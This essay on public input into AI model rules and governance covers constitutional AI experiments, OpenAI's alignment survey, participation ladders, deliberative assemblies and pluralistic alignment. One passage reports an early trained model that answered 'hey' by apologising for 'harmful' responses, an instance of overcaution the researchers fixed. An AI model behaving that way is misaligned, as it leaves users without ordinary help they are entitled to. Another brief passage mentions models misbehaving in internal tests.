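Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, the model answers provocative prompts, criticises and revises its answers using the principles, and then trains on the revisions. In the second, it produces two answers to each prompt, and a grader model picks the one that better fits a given principle. For example, if a user asks for a joke about women drivers, a grader applying the principle on sexism should pick the answer that avoids the stereotype. Many thousands of these choices train another model to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the main model until its answers score well.

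The researchers trained one small model on the public constitution (the Public model) and one on Anthropic's (the Standard model). They kept everything else the same, including the data, the settings and the random seeds. Early versions of both were useless as products. One replied to "hey" by apologising for its earlier "inappropriate and harmful" responses, because the training gave too much weight to avoiding harm. The team fixed this by lowering that weight, which greatly changed the models' behaviour even though no participant had voted on the change.

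| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harm (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The two models were about equally capable and helpful. Elo scores come from head-to-head contests, in this case 500 for each pair of models, and a gap of 22 points means that one model wins about 53 percent of the time. The gap on harm is only just statistically significant, and it is hard to say which model it favours because Huang and colleagues call the score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table. Anthropic's account reports no significant difference.

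The clearest difference was in social bias, measured with a test called BBQ. Its questions don't give the model enough information to answer them. One might mention a grandfather and his grandson, then ask which of them struggles with his phone. A biased model picks the grandfather, but the right answer is that nobody can tell. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, especially disability and physical appearance, though Anthropic called the overall difference small. The public constitution puts more emphasis on accessibility, which may explain the disability result. It also emphasizes impartiality more often, and a model that tends to withhold judgement should do well on BBQ.

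To measure political leaning, the researchers compared the models' answers to opinion surveys with those of Americans across the political spectrum. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives. The Public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the Standard model, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. This is consistent with what the ordinary Americans who wrote its rules had asked for, since a balanced chatbot's answers wouldn't match any one group's opinions.

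The Public model was more forthcoming on questions of fact. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the Standard model refused to answer. However, two of the researchers had written prompts to bring out differences between the models, so such examples don't show how often the models would differ in ordinary use.

The experiment can't show whether the Public model followed the public's principles. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had still not investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle. Both models were also trained on the same prompts, which Anthropic called a likely mistake. A principle about disabled users can have little effect on training if hardly any of the prompts involve disability.

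The experiment also cannot separate the effect of what the public wanted from the effect of how the principles were phrased. More than half of the public principles encourage good behaviour, while Anthropic's mostly discourage bad behaviour. Training a third model on Anthropic's ideas in positive wording would have helped to distinguish these effects. The people who compared the models came from a different company's pool of paid raters. It would also have been useful to let the 1,002 participants try both models and say which they preferred.

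### What Anthropic did next

According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one clause from the public constitution to train a model that it released. The Public model itself was only for research. One clause is little to adopt from a process that drew 38,252 votes, although about half of the public's ideas were already in the company's constitution.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles for Claude with a long document that explains its reasons. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that to use good judgement in new situations, models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways. The company asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback, but its announcement mentions no survey or vote. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reported that the experts came from areas where AI poses higher risks. *Claude's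 constitution* states that Amanda Askell wrote most of the text and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts.

The new format may make public input harder to use. Polis produces short statements that people can accept or reject one at a time, and a company can easily add one to a list. Fitting a thousand people's statements into a long, coherent argument is much harder. Anthropic would need a different method from the one it tried in 2023, such as asking participants to comment on drafts or judge how the model handles difficult cases.

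Anthropic has since consulted more widely, though still by invitation. Its May 2026 *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, participants talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. The company then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Models with the tool misbehaved markedly less in several internal tests, although the researchers don't yet know whether the reminder itself helped or just the pause. Here an outsider's idea reached a model quickly, but Anthropic says only that the discussions "might inform" its work.

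### OpenAI and Meta

In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave $100,000 each to ten outside teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Each team recruited its own participants and asked its own questions, so the programme did not produce a single public verdict. OpenAI then set up its own team to work on the subject.

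In October 2023, Meta held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, in which 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should behave. In Stanford's method, the deliberative poll, a sample of the public receives briefing materials, holds discussions in small groups, can question experts, and answers the same questions before and after. Comparing the answers shows what people learned and which views they changed, which Polis can't do. But one-sided briefing materials could change people's views just as well as balanced ones. Most participants in each country thought it was acceptable for chatbots to draw on past conversations and seem human-like as long as users knew. Both answers would suit a company that wants to sell personalised chatbots, so it matters a good deal who wrote the questions.

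OpenAI tried a more direct approach in 2025. Its rules for how its models should behave are in the Model Spec, which it first published in draft in May 2024 so that people could "understand and discuss" its choices (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). The company later said that it wanted much broader public input in future and was running pilot studies with around 1,000 people (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*). It published the results in August 2025 (*Collective alignment*, 2025).

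The roughly 1,000 participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not read the Model Spec. Ranking answers is easier than judging an abstract principle. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be "balanced", but people may disagree about which of four answers on immigration is balanced.

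OpenAI compared these rankings with the Spec by having a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec's text. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

That 80 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Four answers make six pairs, and two random rankings will agree on half of them on average. If OpenAI counted pairs, a typical participant disagreed with the Spec on about one in six. The model that did the ranking had also trained on human preference data, as OpenAI points out, so it might have matched people's choices partly by predicting what they like. Having the model rank the answers again without the Spec would show how much of the agreement came from the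 Spec.

OpenAI then used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. A reasoning model suggested changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the participants' explanations and wrote proposals, and noticed a concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent that the automated method missed. Staff reviewed the proposals alongside the company's safety policy and product plans, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

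The Spec ranks its rules, and OpenAI said that public proposals to change a rule were less likely to succeed the higher it ranked. That makes sense for a rule against helping to build weapons, but it means the public mainly influences the less important rules. OpenAI has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in methods like this one to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves.

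### The company's question and the company's answer

In an October 2026 interview, Sam Altman defended OpenAI's looser safeguards by arguing that what AI offers people justifies "some bad things happening." Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. None of these exercises put that choice to the public. Participants were asked how a chatbot should talk, on the assumption that the company would build and release it.

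The public has views on the bigger questions. Austin cites polls in which 63 percent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. These are quick reactions, as critics of polling say, but they suggest that a company that asked the public would get uncomfortable answers.

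Developers can reply that most people are better at judging a chatbot's answer than a company's release schedule, and that Polis at least lets participants write their own statements. This is a good reason to ask the public about a chatbot's behaviour first, but not to ask only about that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal with a company's organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by drawing attention away from them.

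All of this input is advisory, so a company can also ignore the answers. OpenAI's defence is that participants judged single conversations and could not see some of the risks. Someone might reasonably like a persuasive political message written for one user without considering the effect of a campaign sending out ten million of them. So the company has some reason to overrule its participants, provided it explains why. OpenAI reported which changes it adopted and which it did not, and it released its data, which is better than what the drafters of the EU's Code did on discrimination.

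A company can also change its rules later. Anthropic calls its constitution a "living document" and promises to keep the current version online, so outsiders can at least see which rules apply. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, wants Anthropic to promise that it will always consult Askell and the latest Claude model about changes and say publicly if it overrules either of them, but this would still leave the public out. Lawfare raised the more basic question of whether outside reviewers will ever have real authority to amend the document.

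Outsiders can only criticise a text that they can follow. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany argues that if Anthropic thought the document too difficult for the public, it should have written a more accessible version. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues take up the company's invitation to critique the document in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*. They want Anthropic to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, including the Universal Declaration, which inspired parts of the old constitution. Anthropic's response to such critics will be better evidence of its openness than the invitation was.

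People who don't use AI are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter that will frighten a tenant into leaving. The landlord can rate the letter, complain about it or switch to another product, but the tenant may never know that a chatbot wrote it. A developer that learns from its users will hear far more often that such letters are too mild than that they are too harsh.

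*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes how Claude's constitution ranks Anthropic's instructions above those of operators (the businesses that build on the model), and operators' instructions above those of users. The tenant gives no instructions and has no place in the ranking. Askell explained to Lawfare that the ranking is not strict and applies to instructions, and that Claude must also consider the interests of users and, to some degree, everyone in society. Askell also suggested that operators could adapt Claude to local values, for instance by giving more weight to social harmony. This would give operators, but not the tenant, more say over the model.

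The 2023 experiment dealt with this problem better than a customer survey would have, because it recruited from the general population. But its screening questions removed people who took little interest in AI, some of whom probably encounter it mainly when others use it on them. A company could recruit such people deliberately. It could show tenants, job applicants and patients what a model writes about people in their position, and ask them to rank the answers.

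### From company policy to public rules

Even an excellent exercise would not settle whether input into a company's policy can make public rules more legitimate. Abiri argues that a company's claim to rightful authority stays fragile without a credible link to an identifiable political community, however good its procedures are. The 1,002 Americans who voted on Polis had no mandate from other Americans, let alone from the Europeans and Indians who use the same models.

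The EU's Code connects company policy to public rules by requiring a company to send the AI Office its specification for how its model should behave. A company could attach the results of a public exercise, and the Office could treat them as useful evidence of what people expect from a chatbot. The results would not be evidence that people accept the model's risks, because someone who ranked four answers about a conspiracy theory has not said what chance of a model helping a terrorist they would accept.

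That distinction will matter more if companies start writing rules for the whole industry. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. They have modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, but unlike FINRA it does not answer to a federal agency. It would be a mistake to let the companies cite a survey about how politely chatbots should behave as public support for those rules.

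Company-run input is most convincing where lawmakers have deliberately left a choice to developers, such as how a chatbot should discuss an election or how warmly it should speak to a lonely user. For public rules, a public body could choose the questions and companies could use their reach to ask them. For example, before it reviews the Code, the AI Office could ask every signatory to put the same questions to a sample of users and non-users. The Office could then publish the full results and explain which answers it followed.

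## The case that input counts only when it has power over the decision

If the AI Office surveyed the public before reviewing the Code, the Office would still choose which answers to follow. Critics think this makes such a survey nearly worthless. In their view, people have a say in a decision only if they can change it against the wishes of those in charge. They also think consultation can do harm by making it look as if the public shared in a decision that officials or companies had already made.

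### A ladder with eight rungs

The best-known version of this criticism comes from American town planning. Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme to improve poor neighbourhoods. In *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she ranked what cities called participation by how much power it gave residents over the result.

| Group | Rungs, from the top | What residents can do |
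|---|---|---|
| Citizen power | Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Run a programme themselves, hold most of the votes on it, or negotiate with officials under agreed rules |
| Tokenism | Placation, consultation, informing | Advise from a few seats on a board, give opinions, or receive information |
| Non-participation | Therapy, manipulation | Attend sessions that officials designed to correct their behaviour or win their support |

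A public meeting in New Haven, Connecticut, shows what Arnstein objected to. Residents of one neighbourhood had played no part in writing the city's grant proposal. Officials told a mostly hostile crowd of 300 that the meeting itself counted as participation in planning, and asked for a show of hands on items that hardly anyone would oppose, such as a health clinic. The residents then demanded control and formed a corporation, which received $110,000 of the city's $117,000 planning grant and held 11 of the 21 seats on the board that would review its plan.

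Arnstein had little faith in surveys either. Poor mothers kept telling researchers that they wanted small playgrounds, but most didn't know what else they could ask for. They might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known free health insurance was possible. Participants in OpenAI's 2025 survey were in a similar position, since they saw only four possible answers to each prompt.

Cities rarely shared power voluntarily. About 15 of the first 75 Model Cities gave residents a significant share of it, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the city to negotiate.

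Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. She acknowledged that real programmes might need 150 rungs and that neither the powerful nor the powerless all want the same things. The ladder also measures only power, not how well it is used, so a residents' board that holds every vote would rank high even if it hired a bad builder.

### The same complaint about AI

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", in which an exercise looks inclusive but mainly serves whoever runs it. They don't use the ladder, but they make much the same complaint about consultation, that designers hold a few workshops and then owe the participants nothing. Workshops can become a performance when a city requires them before granting a building permit. Sloane and colleagues also point out that people already work for AI companies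 without knowing it, for instance when their use of Google Maps produces data for its traffic predictions. They think people should be paid for this work, asked for their consent and able to opt out.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues brought the ladder into the debate in *Power to the People?*. They compare shallow participation to British colonial rule in the 1920s, when administrators governed through local chiefs, which made foreign power look like self-government. In one of their case studies, a Māori community in New Zealand had real power. It recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, then kept the data from outside companies so that it could decide what anyone built with it. The community could refuse because it held something developers wanted. Most people have no such leverage over a general-purpose model, since its developer can do without any one person's writing.

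*The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the "tokenistic middle" of the ladder. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues likewise write in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) that most participatory AI efforts reach only the informing and consulting rungs.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 projects, shows that participants rarely worked on the model itself, even in projects chosen because they gave people influence. Participants helped to define the problem in 85 projects, but took part in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in 9. The atlas classifies 39 projects as led by communities and only 6 as public consultations. This doesn't contradict the critics, because the atlas admits only projects with a documented way for people to influence decisions, which rules out many of the exercises they complain about.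 It is also a curated collection, drawn mostly from public, civic and humanitarian work, so it can't show how common each type is.

### When advice is worth having

The critics' argument has four premises:

1. The point of input is to change decisions.
2. People in charge seldom give up something they want because others ask them to.
3. Advisory input leaves them in charge.
4. An advisory exercise lets them claim that they listened to everyone.

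If these hold, advisory input changes little and makes the decision harder to criticise afterwards.

The third premise is true by definition, but the second leaves out cases in which the people in charge are mistaken. Arnstein describes one in Denver, where planners assumed that poor residents needed lessons in shopping because local stores overcharged them. The residents explained that the storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which hardly anyone else nearby would do. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to create new sources of credit. Nobody had to force them, because they already wanted to help the residents and had only been wrong about how to do it.

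Advice is much weaker when following it would harm the decision-maker's interests. A company that delays a model loses sales, while strangers bear most of the risk if it doesn't delay. The company may understand the public's fears and still release the model. In a conflict like this, people need some way to ensure that ignoring them has consequences, though it doesn't have to be a formal veto. Snohomish County's promise to respond to its assembly is a mild example.

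The fourth premise also holds only in some circumstances. An official can pass off an empty consultation as a real one only if few people know what the participants asked for. If the organiser publishes the requests next to the decision, critics can use the consultation as evidence against the organiser.

Advice helps a good deal in finding mistakes but does little to settle conflicts of interest. Choosing an acceptable level of risk involves both problems, because companies may misjudge what people fear and may also profit from a looser limit.

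### From advice to control in six levels

Ovadya and colleagues offer a more precise scale, the Democracy Levels, on which control passes in stages from an existing authority, such as a company's management or a regulator, to a democratic process. It is modelled partly on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, on which control passes from the driver to the car. Rules for AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, can serve as an example.

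| Level | What moves to the democratic process | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informing the decision | An assembly recommends that companions discourage heavy use, and the company decides what to do about it |
| L2 | Specifying the decision | The assembly writes the actual rules, which take effect unless the company vetoes or amends them in a way it set out beforehand |
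| L3 | Making a binding decision | The company must apply the assembly's rules if they are feasible and within its remit |
| L4 | Starting the process | A new assembly with binding power meets automatically whenever the company plans a new kind of companion |
| L5 | Governing the process | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when assemblies meet and how they work |

If the company does nothing, a recommendation has no effect at L1 but becomes the rule at L2.

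Under L3, the company can still resist, because someone has to decide which rules are feasible. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, the organisers made that judgement when they dropped the statement about reporting illegal activity. If a company makes that judgement alone, it can in effect veto a rule by calling it infeasible.

Giving a process more power is an improvement only if the process is good enough. Ovadya and colleagues warn that doing so too early could bind an authority "to a poorly made decision", and they list 13 qualities to check. Six concern the process itself. An assembly on companions would have to represent the public, hear good evidence, have time to deliberate, produce a rule precise enough to apply, withstand manipulation, and let outsiders follow what it did. Three concern the company, which needs to commit itself publicly, be legally and technically able to keep the promise,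 and fit the assembly into its schedule. The last four concern everyone else. People need to know about the process, be willing to take part and accept it as legitimate, and watchdogs need enough influence to make the company keep its promise.

Three exercises from earlier sections show how the levels apply in practice.

| Exercise | Level | Why | What L2 would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's Advisory Forum | L1 | It advises the Commission, largely on topics the AI Office has picked | Its wording would enter the Code unless the Commission rejected it on grounds set out in advance |
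| OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people | L1 | Staff turned the rankings into proposals and chose among them | Participants would approve the wording, and OpenAI would adopt it by default |
| Snohomish County's assembly | L1 | The council promised to respond, but not to adopt anything | The recommendations would take effect unless the council voted them down |

L1 covers three very different exercises, so it is too broad to help much in comparing what exists today. The Forum is permanent, OpenAI can choose never to repeat its survey, and only the assembly has been promised a response. The Forum also represents organisations and specialists rather than the general public, so it would do poorly on representation even with more power.

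Meta's Oversight Board, by contrast, has power over some decisions, but it was not designed to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues put it at L4 for its decisions about individual posts, which Meta must follow, and at L1 for its advice on policy. A single ladder of power tends to hide that a powerful body may not be democratic.

Ovadya and colleagues think an authority has more reason to hand over a decision when the decision burdens outsiders, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the stakes justify the expense. Their examples include the safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

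Ovadya and colleagues expect some companies to share power out of self-interest, whereas Arnstein found that when Model Cities officials shared it, they nearly always did so because residents had made it too awkward to refuse. So far the AI companies' record looks more like Arnstein's account. Apart from the Oversight Board's rulings on posts, none of the company exercises that Ovadya and colleagues place on their scale goes above L1.

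### Following a comment through a ledger

Even a company that promises to use people's input can lose track of it. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) looked at public documents from four city-planning projects that used AI. None fully explained which contributions had led to which changes, and only one gave its terms for paying participants.

To fix this, Mushkani proposes a Participation Ledger, a machine-readable record that links each contribution to the change it prompted, and each change to a test that anyone with access can rerun on later versions. Stewards, which are organisations such as community groups, act for the contributors. Suppose a city runs a housing chatbot on a company's general-purpose model, and a tenant complains that it told her she had to leave as soon as she got an eviction notice, when she was entitled to a court hearing first.

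| Entry in the ledger | What it would record in this invented case |
|---|---|
| Contribution | The tenant's complaint, which came through a tenants' union. She received $40 and allows its use for testing but not for training |
| Change | The city's contractor instructs the chatbot to mention the hearing in every answer about eviction, and cites the complaint as the reason |
| Test | Twenty questions about eviction, of which at least 19 answers must mention the hearing |
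| First results | The old version mentions it in 4 answers and the new one in all 20 |
| Later result | The company updates its model, and the chatbot now mentions the hearing in only 12 answers |
| Capability Voucher | The union pauses all answers about eviction until the chatbot passes again |
| Participation Credit | The tenant receives another $40 because her test caught the fault |

In an ordinary consultation, the city would fix the fault once, and perhaps nobody would notice when the update brought it back. With the ledger, the tenant's complaint still has an effect after she stops taking part. The voucher gives the union a little power, and the credit recognises her complaint as work with lasting value. Mushkani lets each organisation decide what a credit is worth, so the city would set the amount.

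The voucher works only inside what Mushkani calls the adoption boundary, meaning the systems controlled by the organisation that uses the ledger. The union can stop the city's chatbot, but it can't stop another city from using the same model or make the AI company change it. Even within the boundary, the voucher works only if the city has accepted it in its policies or contracts. Nobody has yet tested the ledger over time in a working public service.

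The ledger also relies on developers to state honestly what prompted each change. A developer could credit a tenant for a change that a big customer had demanded, or leave out an awkward complaint. Mushkani suggests making entries hard to alter unnoticed and having stewards sign them too. A permanent record of who complained could also help a landlord retaliate against contributors. Pseudonyms reduce this risk but don't remove it.

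If the chairs had had to keep a ledger citing the comments behind each change to the draft Code, readers could have seen whose arguments the chairs relied on when they took discrimination off the mandatory list. But a ledger works best for faults that someone can turn into a test. It would be much less useful to a person who thinks the city shouldn't use a chatbot for evictions at all.

### Whether participation changes decisions

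Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what organisations recommend with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, surveyed 130 people who work on AI, and interviewed ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended participation as a way to shift power towards the people a system affects, but only 11 percent of the people surveyed gave this as a reason for involving stakeholders. The most common reason, given by 58 percent, was to understand stakeholders' needs, and the interviews suggest that this mostly meant making something customers would buy.

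| Group | Said their system affects it | Involved it |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

At most one in seven of the developers who thought their system affected the public had involved the public. Kallina and colleagues also found no significant evidence that developers were more likely to involve a group they expected to affect. But only about five people in the survey had involved the public, which weakens that result.

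Developers most often brought in outsiders to try a prototype (42 percent) or test how easy a product was to use (41 percent). By then it is too late to question what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's objectives with its users or the people it would affect, and nearly all said management had set the objectives. Kallina and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 80 articles on academic projects, which found that most projects gave participants no power over the main objectives.

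These results support the critics, although they show more about who took part and when than about what changed afterwards. The survey also covered all kinds of AI, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from a paid online panel, so it may not describe the few companies that build general-purpose models.

Citizens' assemblies have a mixed record. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports that the French government rejected 53 percent of the proposals from its Citizens' Convention for Climate and watered down or otherwise modified another 37 percent, leaving about a tenth accepted as written. In Ireland, assemblies prepared the way for same-sex marriage and legal abortion, but their proposal for fixed parliamentary terms was not adopted. In a referendum, voters in British Columbia rejected an assembly's plan for a new electoral system.

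However, adoption rates are a poor measure of influence. An assembly that recommends what the government already plans to do will score 100 percent without having changed anything. If an assembly moves a reluctant government halfway on a difficult issue, its proposal will be counted as modified, so the 37 percent of the French convention's proposals in that category may include its greatest success. Officials could make influence easier to measure by publishing their plans before an assembly meets.

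Arnstein's account of Philadelphia comes closer to showing what power adds. The city had written a grant application of more than 400 pages and called a hurried meeting to get community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened a protest and won two weeks to study the text. They replaced the weak advisory role it gave residents with a strong power-sharing agreement, which the city included word for word. Their organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month for its staff and planning work. Pressure clearly changed this decision, but Arnstein chose the example to make a point and was writing too early to say whether the neighbourhood was better off for it.

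Formal obligations don't guarantee results either. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal requirements on AI that found public records of the US government carrying out fewer than 40 percent of them. Someone also needs to check that a binding recommendation is carried out.

### Accepting an unwanted decision

Governments also hope that participation will make people more willing to accept decisions they dislike. Germann and colleagues tested this in a survey experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland. Participants stated their view on a policy and then read about an invented decision that went against it. In some versions, an assembly chosen by lottery had considered the issue first, and the authorities either followed or overruled its recommendation. The final decision came from either parliament or a referendum.

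People thought the process fairer and were more willing to accept the result when an assembly had taken part, but mainly in versions where the authorities followed its advice. It made no difference whether parliament or the voters had overruled the assembly. Referendums considerably increased acceptance with or without an assembly. Most of the gains came from people with little trust in politics.

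This fits the critics' view that people care about influence as well as being heard, but there is another possible explanation. Every participant was on the losing side, so the assembly must have disagreed with them if the authorities followed its recommendation, and agreed with them if the authorities overruled it. Participants who were told that the assembly's recommendation was followed therefore learned that ordinary citizens had studied the issue and reached the opposite conclusion, which alone could make defeat easier to accept. A further experiment could give some participants the same information from an opinion poll, to see how much of the effect remains.

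Who sits in the assembly matters too. In a later experiment with 1,308 people, Germann again found that an assembly could substantially increase the perceived legitimacy of a decision, but warned about even minor biases in its membership. *Fair Enough?*, by Paulis, Pilet and colleagues, used Luxembourg's 2022 climate assembly to study how people react to learning who took part. People who had been neutral or opposed to assemblies became more willing to accept the outcome when they learned that the assembly fairly represented groups like their own, though the effect did not extend to everyone.

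None of these experiments was about AI, and all of them measured only perceived legitimacy. No assembly had met in the Irish experiment. Reading a short description of one made people more willing to accept a decision, and a government could describe a sham assembly in the same way. People may turn against a process once they know that the authorities ignored the advice, but that protects only those who find out. Everyone in the experiment read about the outcome, while few people will check what happened to an assembly's recommendations two years later.

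Gaikwad and colleagues describe a related danger, "legitimacy before protection", in which people come to trust a government's handling of AI before they have any binding way to challenge it. They interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and analysed 49 documents from 19 states. North Carolina keeps inventories of its own AI systems and has published a plan with owners and dates for each recommendation. It also tells its agencies to notify people whom its AI may affect, but the document containing that instruction states that it creates no enforceable right. A benefits claimant who isn't told that AI influenced a decision therefore can't use the instruction to demand anything. The inventories and the plan could still increase people's trust, though Gaikwad and colleagues present this as a risk to test and have not shown that trust has risen.

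### The costs of binding power

Making all input binding creates problems of its own, even if advice is often too weak. Suppose an assembly decides that companies must test every new model for 90 days, and the rule takes effect automatically. A year later, the 90-day requirement is delaying an urgent safety fix. The assembly's members have gone home, and voters can't remove them. The company and the legislature can both deny responsibility, since the company only followed the rule and the legislature didn't write it.

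Binding power also gives outsiders more reason to try to capture a process. A company that has little reason to lobby 40 residents who can only advise a county would have a great deal of reason if they could block a product. Arnstein took a similar worry seriously. The objections to community control she listed included new leaders as opportunistic as the old ones, higher costs, divided public services, and the risk that residents might win control of a programme without enough money to run it. An assembly with power over safety tests but no budget for experts would be in the same position.

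Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Ovadya and colleagues allow a decision to be binding for a limited time, such as two years, and they treat the need for an emergency response as a reason to delegate less. With an exception for urgent fixes, the 90-day rule would do much less damage. But someone would have to decide which fixes are urgent, and it would be better if voters could remove that person.

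Elected politicians can neglect a small group of voters for years without losing an election. Arnstein's example is the New York neighbourhood of Bedford-Stuyvesant, which had 450,000 people, about as many as Cincinnati, yet received no urban renewal money in the programme's first 15 years. Its residents could vote, but they were a small part of a city of eight million. People harmed by an AI system may be in the same position, particularly if they are few or scattered across a country.

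L2 deals with both weaknesses fairly well if elected representatives hold the veto. An assembly's rule would take effect unless legislators voted it down, so they could not block it by ignoring it. Their constituents would also know who had voted against it.

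## What pluralism requires when people disagree

An assembly with real power over a rule still has to decide what to do when its members disagree. Some may want companies to be free to publish their AI models, while others think this is reckless. Evidence can settle only part of that dispute. Writers on AI often call for "pluralism" in such cases, but they mean three different things by it.

Political scientists usually use "pluralism" to mean competition among many organised interests, none of which dominates. The drafting of the EU's Code was formally pluralist in this sense, but providers had better access than anyone else.

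Philosophers more often use "pluralism" to mean that reasonable people hold conflicting values that more discussion won't reconcile. Competition among organised groups doesn't guarantee that anyone voices these values. Fifty trade associations can compete fiercely even though they all want cheaper compliance. Members of a family can disagree deeply about religion without any of them belonging to an organisation.

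AI researchers call a model pluralistic when its answers reflect varied values. A company could build such a model without asking anybody about the rules it should follow.

### Models that reflect more than one view

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can be pluralistic. Suppose 45 percent of a country's people think companies should publish a model only after safety tests, 35 percent think they should be free to publish, and 20 percent think they should never publish. Someone asks a chatbot what companies should do.

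| Type of pluralism | What the chatbot does | Where it helps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out all three views in one answer | Advice on contested questions | Someone must decide which views are reasonable enough to include |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from whichever view the user requests | Users who want a model to fit their own values | The answer may be a stereotype of the people who hold the view |
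| Distributional | Over 100 conversations, gives the three views about 45, 35 and 20 times | Simulating surveys | Someone must choose the population, and a common opinion can be a harmful one |

Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. It seems the best fit for a chatbot that gives advice. A distributional chatbot would tell 20 users in 100 that companies should never publish, without telling them that most people disagree.

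Sorensen and colleagues presented early evidence that training models to be helpful and safe reduces distributional pluralism. Similarly, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated after instruction training than before it in all ten comparisons, meaning that the probabilities they gave to answers were less accurate. A new training method often corrected this. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* gives a more reassuring explanation for the loss of variety: trained models write longer answers that combine views the untrained model would have given separately.

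That would be a good trade if the longer answers covered most views, but the models researchers have tested did this rather poorly. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, asked 1,208 Americans to write their views on contested questions, vote on one another's statements, and rate how well eight models' answers represented their views. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. A model counted as covering a view if the people who held it rated the model's answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

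On gun control, for example, the participants formed six groups. An answer that satisfied only the largest group (61 percent) and a small group with a mixed position (5 percent) would score two out of six, or 0.33, even though those groups included about two-thirds of the participants. Across 60 questions, the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. The best answers from all eight models together would have reached only 0.69. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, so today's scores may well be higher.

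People tended to see models that covered more views as more politically slanted. That comparison used only seven models and 15 questions, but it suggests that training a model to seem neutral could lead it to leave out some people's views.

A model may also narrow its answer to suit the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views once users had revealed their own. A user who mentions supporting open release may therefore hear less of the case against it, which is probably what they know least about.

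In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works and warned against claims that go beyond the evidence. A model that changes its answers when a user asks it to speak for farmers may just be repeating clichés about farmers, so researchers need to compare its answers with what farmers say. A good overall match can also hide large errors. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group favour a proposal, a model that swaps the two figures will still predict the overall 50 percent correctly.

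A regulator could use a good Overton model to list the positions on a rule before drafting begins, but would then have to choose a single rule rather than present several answers, as a chatbot can.

### Shared terms or open conflict

The dispute over whether to publish a model's weights is a hard case for anyone who hopes people will agree on one rule. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run, study and adapt the model, and can also train away its safeguards. Supporters of open release say it lets outsiders check a model and stops a few companies from controlling AI. Opponents reply that no company can recall weights once people have copied them, so a dangerous model would stay available permanently.

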